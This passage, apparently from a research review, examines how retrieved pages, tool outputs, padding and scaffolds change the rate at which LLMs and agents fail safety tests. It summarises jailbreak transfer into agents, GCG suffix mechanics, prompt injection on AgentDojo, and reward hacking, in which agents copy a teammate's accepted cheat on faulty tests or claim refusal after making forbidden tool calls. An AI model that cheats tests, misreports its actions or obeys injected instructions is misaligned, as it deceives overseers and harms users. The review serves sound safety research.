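| Relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Model fetches a relevant page after reading the request | 2.66 |
| Model fetches a relevant page first and gets the request in the next turn | 2.44 |
| Model fetches a page that is relevant but opposes the harmful act | 2.25 |
| Model fetches an irrelevant page | 1.72 |

When scores of 3 or more count as failures, fetching a relevant page raised the failure rate from 28.7% to 47.1%, a persistence ratio of 1.64. With irrelevant pages, harm was at about its original level. Even pages that opposed the harmful act made seven of the eight models more harmful than no page did. In one case, a page on how to evacuate a building led a model to write a bomb threat it otherwise refused to write. Harm was greater with pages that enabled the act, but these were different pages, and differences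 in length or authority may also have contributed.

Shortening the pages did not remove the effect. With summaries, the score was 0.58 points higher than for the request alone. When the system returned only the passages that best matched the harmful request, the score was 0.88 points higher, about the same increase as with full pages.

The effect was much smaller on most of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested. Pages that opposed the harmful act raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by 0.22 on DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 on two Gemini Flash models. All six scores rose, but this is weak evidence for the models that almost always refuse. Claude Sonnet's score without a page was already 1.00, the lowest possible, so it could not fall.

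Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, let five models decide whether to search. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without search, 68% with a Wikipedia search and 55% with a web search. GPT-4o-mini refused 96%, 85% and 89% under the same conditions. They concluded that the decline is largely independent of the retrieved content, because it persisted when they changed how much the agents retrieved and how accurately. But a deeper or more accurate search still returns text about the user's topic. The two studies that substituted unrelated documents found little or no increase in harm, which suggests that the topic matters.

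When a model can choose whether to search, the wording of the trigger also affects whether there are any documents at all. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave models the address of a page and asked them either to use it for a harmful task or to summarise it. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests and 93% to 99% of the summaries. In seven open models, replacing the words for the harmful action with neutral ones changed the fetch rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for the words that named the topic. The overall failure rate therefore has two parts:

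P(F) = P(fetch) × P(F | fetch) + P(no fetch) × P(F | no fetch)

Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it answered many of the others from its own knowledge, and 67% of all its responses were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses in 60% of the cases where it fetched the page and in none of the others. The page may not have caused all of those failures, since a model probably fetches pages mainly for requests it is already likely to answer.

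Some agents write their own search queries, which adds a step between the trigger and the documents. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that harmful answers from these agents tend to accompany unsafe queries. Agents rewarded for safe queries as well as safe and useful answers gave over 90% fewer harmful answers than an agent trained only to be useful. The agents used small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

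The closest evidence on leading models from 2026 involves image tools instead of retrieved documents. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that included pictures, with and without tools for tasks such as enlarging part of a picture or reading its text. All 11 models refused less often when they had tools. The share of requests they failed to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

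These increases may have a different cause from the ones with web pages. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the average failure rate hardly changed (34.0% and 34.2%). Using a tool seemed to matter more than what it returned, whereas in the tests with documents, most of the effect disappeared when the web pages were irrelevant. The results therefore can't show how much a relevant document would change the behaviour of these newer models.

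## Do triggers survive inside an agent that uses tools?

Many triggers still work inside an agent, at rates that vary with the model, the agent's task and the type of message that carries the trigger. Plain harmful requests often work better with tools than in chat. The evidence is weaker for prompts that a tester has refined against a bare model. It comes mainly from Wicaksono and colleagues, who did not measure how often their prompts would work again on the bare model.

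### Fifteen prompts at 29 points in an agent's work

Wicaksono and colleagues built a sales assistant for online shops from six agents. One talks to the user, one manages report writing, and four specialists work under the manager. Together they can run Python code, search the web and query a knowledge base. All six agents used GPT-OSS-20B, set to do little reasoning before answering. The team gave the assistant four ordinary requests and recorded the 29 model calls that followed, each with its full context.

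For the attacks, they drew 50 harmful objectives from a public collection called HarmBench and kept the 38 that the bare model refused. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then attacked the bare model, rewriting its prompt after each response for up to four rounds. GPT-4o-mini also scored the responses for harmfulness, and only the top score counted as a success. The attacks succeeded for 15 of the 38 objectives, or 39%.

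The team then added each of the 15 successful prompts to the end of the recorded context at each point. They presented the prompt as a message from the user, as a message from the model or, at points where the last message involved a tool call, as the output of a tool. In another version, they used a bridging text to connect the prompt to the agent's work. In a follow-up, Wicaksono and colleagues did the same with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 22 prompts and 27 points.

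| How the prompt appeared | Success on GPT-OSS-20B | Success on Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 57% | 28% |
| Model message | 42% | 12% |
| Tool output | 40% | 0% |
| User message with bridging text | 40% | 53% |

Success also varied from point to point, from 13% to 87% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 0% to 68% on Gemini. Some of this spread is due to chance. If all 29 points had the same true rate, near 50%, 15 tries at each would still produce a gap of about 50 percentage points between the best and worst results. The actual gap on GPT-OSS-20B was 74 percentage points, so the context probably had an effect too.

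In a second experiment, the team ran a new search at each of the 29 points for 15 of the 23 objectives that had failed on the bare model. This time the attacking model could read the agent's context, and some objectives succeeded. The average success rate was 46% at points where the agent was calling a tool and 37% elsewhere. Context length, which ranged from 2,000 to 5,500 tokens, had no linear relationship with success.

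### Reruns in identical contexts

When the team reran the successful prompts from this second search in the same contexts, up to five times each, the prompts lost 50% to 80% of their effect. At one point the success rate fell from 67% to 20%. A change of context cannot explain this fall, because the contexts were identical, although Wicaksono and colleagues describe the vulnerabilities as highly context-dependent. The same pattern would appear if the search had kept prompts that succeeded by chance.

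The 15 prompts from the bare model came from a similar search, and the team did not rerun them on that model. All 15 had succeeded once, so their starting rate was 100% by selection. If they would have worked in 90% of reruns, the 57% rate inside the agent gives a persistence ratio of 0.63. But if they would have lost 50% to 80% of their effect, as the later prompts did, the baseline is 20% to 50% and the ratio is 1.1 to 2.9. The agent may therefore have weakened or strengthened the prompts.

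Selection has the opposite effect on the objectives that succeeded only inside the agent, which the team chose because one search on the bare model had failed. If all 38 objectives were equally difficult, each with a 39% chance of success in a four-round search, a second such search on the bare model would succeed for 39% of the earlier failures, and a five-round search for about 47%. These figures are close to the averages inside the agent. Real objectives differ in difficulty, so a second search would probably succeed less often, but only running it would show how much less. The search inside the agent was also much longer, with up to 145 rounds per objective across the 29 points.

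The comparison between user and model messages is more reliable because the same prompts went into the same contexts. The figure for tool outputs comes from fewer points. All the results are based on a small set of prompts, one assistant, one recorded session per model and a single judge, which also wrote the attacks.

The team also froze the contexts, testing one call at a time without letting the agent continue. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) defends such tests by arguing that a model keeps no memory between calls, so its context contains everything it needs for the next output. This supports using a frozen context to measure the failure rate at that point, but the test doesn't show how often a running agent reaches that point or whether later tool output would stop the harm.

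An agent's instructions can matter as much as its recorded history. In the 2026 version of the study, Wicaksono and colleagues used their results to rewrite the agents' prompts automatically. The average success rate of the transferred attacks fell from 45.3% to 8.2% on GPT-OSS-20B, and from 16.7% to 6.4% on Gemini. The improvement may be smaller for attacks not used in the rewriting.

### The same request in chat and with tools

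Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, moved the same harmful requests from chat to tool use in steps. The requests came from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, each supplied with the tools needed to carry it out. They first told the model to act as an agent but gave it no tools. Next, they showed it the tools but told it to answer in ordinary prose. Finally, they left it free to act and explicitly told it to do so. The table gives refusal rates for four of the eight open models.

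| Model | Chat | Agent instructions | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Agent instructions alone made little consistent difference, but all eight models refused less often once they could see the tools. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the sales assistant, went from almost no failures in chat to failures on about a fifth of the requests. These were plain requests, so the result does not come from a search that kept prompts that happened to work. But it may partly reflect the scoring, which changed at the step where refusals began to fall. A judge model scored the first two conditions, and a program scored the others by looking for calls to the harmful tools.

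Refusals were also easier to break when the model had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and gave GCG, the program that tunes suffixes, up to 40 steps to overcome the refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded for 83% of the requests with tools and none in chat. On Gemma-4-12B, it succeeded for 20% with tools and none in chat. Because GCG tuned a separate suffix for each setting, these results show how easily it can find a trigger in each one, not whether a trigger found in chat still works with tools.

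An overall failure rate can hide failures that appear only with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Simple programs checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required approval.

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe tool call | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat |
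|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Three of the five models made unsafe tool calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat, but even these three made unsafe calls for 10% to 29% of the requests they had refused in chat. As with retrieved documents, rerunning only the original failures would miss all of these unsafe calls. The second column divided by the first is not a valid persistence ratio, because harmful text and an unsafe call are different failures.

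Chance may explain some of the results in the last column, since each refusal comes from a single chat run. The versions with tools also differed in wording because they named specific tools.

A low rate of unsafe calls can mean that a model rarely uses its tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026; not the study by Wicaksono and colleagues) found the same problem in six commercial and open models. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share with no forbidden call was 11% to 24% for all six.

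The wording of the standing instructions had a large effect. A reminder to check authorisation before each call raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Encouragement to use tools proactively lowered it to 16%. Cartagena and Teixeira did not run the requests in chat, so these figures do not show the effect of adding tools.

A comparison of the text and actions within each run showed that GPT-5.2, when encouraged to use tools, refused in its final message in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a browser agent running on GPT-5.1 that posted a spam review and then said it could not help with spam.

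### The software around the model

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six leading models the same test questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's calls. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and unnecessary refusals. One scaffold let the model work in a loop with three simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. Each of these two changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point.

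The third scaffold split each question into parts for separate calls and lowered the score by 7.3 points. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the calls handling the parts no longer received the full original input. The averages also don't show that some models' scores moved in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

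The small effect of the tool loop is compatible with the large effect that Rodríguez and colleagues found. Gringras's tools were a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and the model used one in only about a quarter of the recorded runs. The AgentHarm tools could carry out the harmful request itself.

Web agents need software, often called a harness, that converts pages into a form the model can read and carries out the model's decisions as clicks and typing. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several harnesses with several models against harmful requests, hostile instructions in web pages and deceptive page designs. Attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time across the open-source harnesses. The harness, the model and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects, so a model that is safer than others in one harness may not be safer in another.

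An attack on a web agent can also fail because the agent can't find the right button. Wu and colleagues therefore paired every attack with a harmless task that required the same steps. They counted a failed attack as a defence only if the agent could complete the harmless task. Without this check, an incapable agent looks safe, as Gemma-7B did when it read retrieved documents poorly.

### The user's task

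AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. As *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes it, each test pairs a legitimate user task with an attacker's task in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service or office. Researchers can therefore change the user's task while keeping the attacker's task the same.

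*AutoDojo* (2026) groups the user tasks by how much they leave for the agent to decide. In the banking tests, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open, 23.2% in the middle group, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. For example, an attacker who can alter a letter has much more influence over an agent told to follow the instructions in that letter than over one told to pay a stated sum to a stated account.

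The attacker's goal matters in a similar way. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares fixed goals with goals close to what the user had asked for. These are the success rates for a single attempt on AgentDojo:

| Attacker's goal | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Close to the user's task, incorrect result | 13.7% | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| Close to the user's task, harmful result | 2.1% | 1.4% | 4.2% |

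With three attempts, the rate for incorrect results on GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 32.4%. A test with only fixed goals would suggest that all three models resist nearly every injection and hide most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

The task also determines whether and when an agent reads the trigger. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), the same injected text, tested on the same model, succeeded 50% of the time in one simulated household task and 90% in another. The second task required the robot to visit more places, which took it past the object the attacker wanted it to handle. Each combination of task, attack and channel had only five runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that injected text was more effective when the agent encountered it early in its work.

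### Genuine tool results in the wrong task

A tool result can cause a failure even if nobody has written anything hostile. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a correct result from one task and delivered it, unchanged, to an agent working on another. In their example, an agent asked to cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 from a separate task and cancels order 1837 instead. Such mix-ups can happen when software stores results and reuses them after an interruption. Zhi and colleagues cite a real vulnerability in a widely used software kit for connecting models to tools, which could send correct responses to the wrong client.

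The tests covered eight models with three agent frameworks in seven settings, such as email, banking and file sharing, with ten runs for each combination. A separate program checked whether the agent had left the simulated system in a wrong state. The agent did so in 64.9% of runs on average. Model averages ranged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 94.3%.

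The choice of model explained about 74% of the variation between combinations, and the framework less than 1%. The framework could still matter in a particular case, since Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors in the email task with one framework and failed every time with another. The small average effect is compatible with the findings on web harnesses, because those harnesses differ in which parts of a page they show the model, whereas in this test the misplaced result reached the model in almost every run.

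Ten runs are enough to separate very high error rates from very low ones, but not to establish that a rate is zero. On the file-sharing task, Qwen3.8-Max made no errors in ten runs but had a 7% error rate in 30 runs. GPT-5.5's error rate on the same task was 70% in ten runs and 87% in 30. Zhi and colleagues report an average error rate of 98.9% across all 19 settings and four types of misplaced result, but that figure comes from GPT-5.5 with a single framework.

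The other three types involve the right object at the wrong time, such as an outdated approval or a result that has already led to an action. Qwen3.8-Max, which had rejected results about the wrong file, failed every time on these. GPT-5.5 always acted on the old approval when the state of a file changed without notice, but did so in 20% of runs when the context said that the approval had been revoked.

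The similarity between the two tasks mattered in one setting but not in another. GPT-5.5 ignored every result from an unrelated task in the email task, but acted on every one in the file-sharing task. Software outside the model was more reliable than the model's judgement. In tests with GPT-5.5, software that matched each result to the call that requested it removed all the errors without blocking legitimate actions.

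### Text from users and text from tools

The drop in refusals when tools are present appeared in all eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, and in all 11 that Takehi and colleagues tested with image tools. The effect of a message's role varies more across models. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.0 Flash both followed the transferred prompts most often when they came from the user, but the bridging text made those prompts less effective on GPT-OSS-20B and more effective on Gemini.

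*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that a harmless message, a refusal from the search tool, had a larger effect than a prompt instruction on some models and a smaller effect on others. The test measured how often agents declined to answer questions that their document collection could not answer. On average, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 24.4% of the time. The instruction raised this to 32.3%, and the tool's refusal raised it to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction raised the rate from 1.4% to 17.3%, but the tool's refusal raised it only to 3.2%.

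A model that distrusts instructions in tool output may still trust the information in it. Zhi and colleagues took the misplaced results from their email and file-sharing tests and added an explicit instruction to act on the wrong object. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made no errors with this hostile instruction, but both often failed when given the same results without it.

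## Why does added text suppress some failures and create others?

Added text can change a failure rate in at least five ways. It can put distance between the trigger and the answer, compete with the trigger for the model's attention, present the request in a format that safety training did not cover, supply facts that change the right action, or give the model examples to imitate. Most of these can either raise or lower the rate. For example, a document can suppress a failure by weakening the trigger, but it can also weaken the instruction that was preventing the failure.

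### Position and distance from the answer

Chat software places a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG's unreadable suffixes work mainly through these tokens. They paired about 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful instructions, mostly on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. In a sample of 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all failed when the researchers blocked information from passing from the suffix to the fixed tokens, but blocking it from reaching other parts of the text rarely had this effect. When they copied the model's internal values at the fixed tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same instructions, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

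Inserting text between a suffix and the answer might therefore stop the suffix from working, though Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test this. Distance from the answer is a poor explanation for the tuned prompts that stopped working when An and colleagues added retrieved documents. If their template followed the order of their formula, the documents came before the question, so the suffix was still right next to the answer.

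The direct test is to move the added text without changing it. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail* with agents working on AgentHarm tasks. For two models, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, the ability to complete harmful tasks declined faster when random padding came after the task description than when it came before.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid unsafe passages at different points in harmless text and gave the result to safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. The classifiers detected passages at the start or end more often than passages in the middle. For user prompts, the gap grew from about 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 points at about 16,000 words. Distance from the end of the input can't be all that matters, because text at the start would then have the least influence.

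### Competition for attention

To produce each token, a model combines information from earlier tokens and gives each one a weight. These attention weights sum to 1, so added tokens take weight from the ones already there. In a simplified case, one important token scores d points higher than n other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is:

w = e^d / (e^d + n)

With d = 5, the weight falls from 60% among 100 other tokens to 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. Real models calculate many sets of weights in each layer, so the dilution is less regular.

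Chen and colleagues separated the effect of this dilution from that of length. In one set of tests, they surrounded the unsafe passage with harmless Wikipedia text. In the other, they repeated the unsafe passage to reach the same length without diluting it.

| Input | Unsafe inputs detected at 256 words | Unsafe inputs detected at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage with harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
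| Unsafe passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

Most of the fall therefore came from dilution. In the six classifiers whose internals the team examined, attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the filler grew.

Lost attention may not fully explain the missed detections, since restoring it recovered only some of them. When the classifiers could read only the unsafe passage, detection on the longer inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Multiplying attention on the passage by eight, in the 5% of components that seemed most specialised for finding it, raised detection by only 6.4 points. The other components may explain the difference, but this experiment supports only a modest role for the ones that the team changed. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage also slightly improved detection, although one might expect similar text to compete more strongly.

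In a model that answers requests, competition between parts of the prompt can cause a failure as well as suppress one. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to the last fixed token before the answer. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, and in successful attacks the harmful instruction contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to dominate more (correlation 0.55). When they cut the largest 1% of contributions from the user's message to a tenth, the attack success rate fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% in three small models, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

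Retrieved documents might weaken a suffix by taking some of its influence, but Ben-Tov and colleagues did not add documents. Their results suggest that the suffix does more than make the model begin its reply with a particular phrase. Even when they supplied that phrase themselves, cutting the suffix off from the fixed tokens made more than 60% of attacks fail for most suffixes.

### Standing instructions that fade

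A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context, can also lose influence. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared system prompts with adapters, which are small changes to a model's weights or internal activity that apply at every token. They trained the adapters on invented conversations and stories that illustrate the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They ran the main tests on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

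In Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, a safety instruction in the system prompt lowered the success rate of one family of jailbreaks by 20.5 points, and a summary of the constitution lowered it by 43.2 points. They then inserted text from a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and the attack. The adapters kept working at every length of added text, but system prompts protected the model less as the text grew, and eventually the attacks succeeded more often with a system prompt than without one.

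Distance and competition can both explain why the instruction became less protective, but not why it became harmful. If an instruction has lost all its influence, the model should fail as often as it does without the instruction.

The padding also affected the undefended model:

| Tokens of padding | 0 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 55.2% | 47.5% | 49.4% | 54.1% | 64.1% |

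The persistence ratio is 0.86 with 8,192 tokens of padding and 1.16 with 65,536, so text from the same book made the failure less common at the shorter length and more common at the longer one. Lowet and Kurzeja used only this family of attacks because padding changed the undefended model's results too much for the other families.

### Formats that safety training did not cover

Developers use mainly written answers to train models to refuse, so the training may not carry over to tool calls. Gupta and colleagues looked inside their five models for a cause of the unsafe tool calls that followed refusals in chat. In each model, they identified a refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. When tools were available, the pattern was weaker in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker pattern was associated with unsafe calls.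 When one case with an unsafe call was paired with one without, comparing the pattern's strength in the two correctly identified the unsafe case 76% to 86% of the time.

But the weaker pattern is only part of the cause, because restoring it to its strength in chat prevented fewer than half of the unsafe calls in most models (the range across models was 13% to 90%). When it did prevent an unsafe call, the model usually made no tool call at all rather than a safer one.

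The strictest version of the format explanation predicts that training on written refusals will not change tool use. Nawal and colleagues tested this by training models on plain-text refusals without tool calls. Afterwards, the rate at which the models fetched web pages for harmful requests fell by 61.5 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 54.8 points in Hermes-3, but only 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The training did not give clear results in every model, and the three successes come from one training run each. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters also carried over to a new format. They stopped most attacks that embed a request in a programming task, even though their training data contained no harmful requests. Refusal training can therefore extend to formats it did not include, but not reliably.

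### Facts that change the right action

Added text can also contain information that should affect the decision. Suppose a message in the office archive gives the outside partners permission to see the sales figures. Sending them the file is then no longer a failure, and a judge that still counts it as one will report a problem that doesn't exist.

A tester can check whether a fact causes a change by replacing it with a sentence that lacks the information and leaving everything else the same. Vaid (2026) made many such replacements in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The experiments used programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could submit honest code, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. The instructions always forbade cheating.

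Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which automatically labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two groups may have differed in other ways, because the first cheats came from live teammates and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. Later experiments avoided this by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, which had the largest rise. The 44% rate is much higher than 7% mainly because of one sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated with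 this sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

Vaid also edited the record while leaving the accepted cheat in it:

| Edit | Model | Cheating without the edit | Cheating with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| The test is known to be faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| The test is known to be faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| The test is known to be faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
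| The record is for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

The effect of an added sentence depended on its meaning. On GPT-4.1, the note about the faulty test lowered cheating by 42 points, while the header about information lowered it by only 6. Cheating was still forbidden in every case, but the accepted label changed what the agents treated as permitted. In their written reasoning, they often gave the label as their reason for cheating.

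### Examples that the model imitates

The labels do not explain all of the cheating. When Vaid removed them and left the rest of the record unchanged, 74 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels. When an AI reviewer decided what to accept, it rejected almost every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Whatever its label, a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

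Most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat depended on the agent still having the earlier exchange in its context. When agents continued in the same conversation to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Imitation wasn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

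A model's own replies can also serve as examples. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh turn. Later in the longest conversations, the simulated user's messages became less harmful, but the model's replies did not become safer to match. Its earlier unsafe replies were still in the context and may have influenced the later ones, but the experiment did not test this directly by removing them.

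*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against imitation as a general explanation. The researchers filled the context of several Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of example questions and answers, then asked a harmful question. If the models were imitating the examples, harmful ones should have worked best. On the Llama models, harmless examples and meaningless text worked at least as well. Only a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training behaved as imitation would predict, because harmful examples made it less safe and harmless ones had little effect.

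The prompts in these comparisons also contained a hostile instruction. When the instruction was harmless instead, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full, so the filler mainly changed how well an existing trigger worked.

### Length and meaning

Kim and colleagues concluded that length matters more than content. With hostile instructions, attack success first rose at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the maximum length. Wicaksono and colleagues found no linear relationship between length and success inside their agent and concluded the opposite. But their contexts covered a much narrower range of lengths, and a linear test can miss a rise followed by a fall. Their contexts also differed in content, which could have hidden a small effect of length.

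Hadeliya and colleagues varied length over a much wider range and found that refusal rates did not change in the same direction across models. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5 continued to refuse at a high rate, though some of its tasks used shorter padding.

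Refusal rates sometimes fell without an increase in harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so part of its apparent gain in safety came from a loss of ability. Testers need harmless tasks to distinguish safety from inability, as they do with Gemma-7B's failure to read retrieved documents.

Meaning has an effect of its own. Cheating fell by tens of points when Vaid changed a few words in a record, and in the tests with web pages, safe documents led to unsafe answers mainly when they were on the right topic. Length also has an effect when the meaning stays the same, since detection fell by 18 points when Chen and colleagues only repeated the unsafe passage. To separate the two effects in a new system, a tester can compare different texts of equal length, then the same kind of text at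 three or more lengths, because the results with the book about horses show that two are not enough.

### Combining effects in log-odds

Percentages are awkward to add, because a trigger that raises the failure rate by 60 points can't do so from a starting rate of 70%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and rates below 50% have negative log-odds. In the simplest model, an ordinary input has a base value b, the trigger adds t and the added text adds c:

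log-odds of failure = b + t + c

In this invented example, b is −5, t is +6 and c is −3.

| Input | Log-odds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −5 | 0.7% |
| Trigger | −5 + 6 = 1 | 73% |
| Ordinary with the addition | −5 − 3 = −8 | 0.03% |
| Trigger with the addition | −5 + 6 − 3 = −2 | 12% |

The persistence ratio is 0.16. For a stronger trigger with t = +10, the same addition lowers the rate only from 99% to 88%, a ratio of 0.89. One document can therefore suppress most occurrences of one failure but few of another, even though it shifts the log-odds of both by the same amount.

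This model can't describe a trigger that works only in one context. Suppose the failure rate is 0.7% for an ordinary input, for the trigger alone and for the addition alone, but 73% for the trigger and the addition together. The first three rates require b = −5, t = 0 and c = 0, so the model predicts 0.7% for the combination as well. To fit the fourth rate, it needs an interaction term k that applies only when both are present:

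log-odds of failure = b + t + c + k

Here k is +6. Low failure rates can make an interaction appear where there is none. Suppose k is 0, b is −9, and t and c are both +5. The trigger alone and the addition alone each cause failures in 1.8% of runs, and together they cause failures in 73%. With 20 runs per cell, a tester would see failures only when the trigger and the addition are combined about half the time, and might conclude that the trigger works only with the addition.

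A change in the direction of an effect is better evidence of an interaction. If system prompts and padding didn't interact, a system prompt that made attacks less successful without padding would also do so with any amount of padding. In Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, system prompts made attacks more successful once there was enough padding, so their effect depended on the padding.

Vaid's results contain a smaller interaction. In some experiments, an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled as accepted. The warning multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.04 in the main comparison and by 0.14 when the cheat had been accepted. If it had multiplied them by 0.04 in both cases, about 57% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat would still have cheated. Much of the gap between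 20% and 82% therefore arises because agents that saw an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat even without the warning, and the rest arises because the warning had a weaker effect on them. This calculation is approximate because Vaid adjusted the odds ratios for differences between the programming problems.

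## What changes when the added inputs depend on the model's earlier outputs?

Added inputs that depend on the model's earlier outputs, such as tool results and users' replies, vary from run to run because the model's actions partly determine what it reads next.

### The probability of a trajectory

Each step of a run has two parts. The model writes an output, and the environment, which means everything outside the model, including tools and users, sends something back. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of all these parts:

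P(τ | x) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

- τ is the trajectory and x is the original input.
- ∏ means that the terms for all steps, from t = 1 to the last, are multiplied together.
- aₜ is the model's output at step t, and oₜ is what the environment sends back.
- hₜ is the prefix, made up of x and all the outputs and responses before step t.
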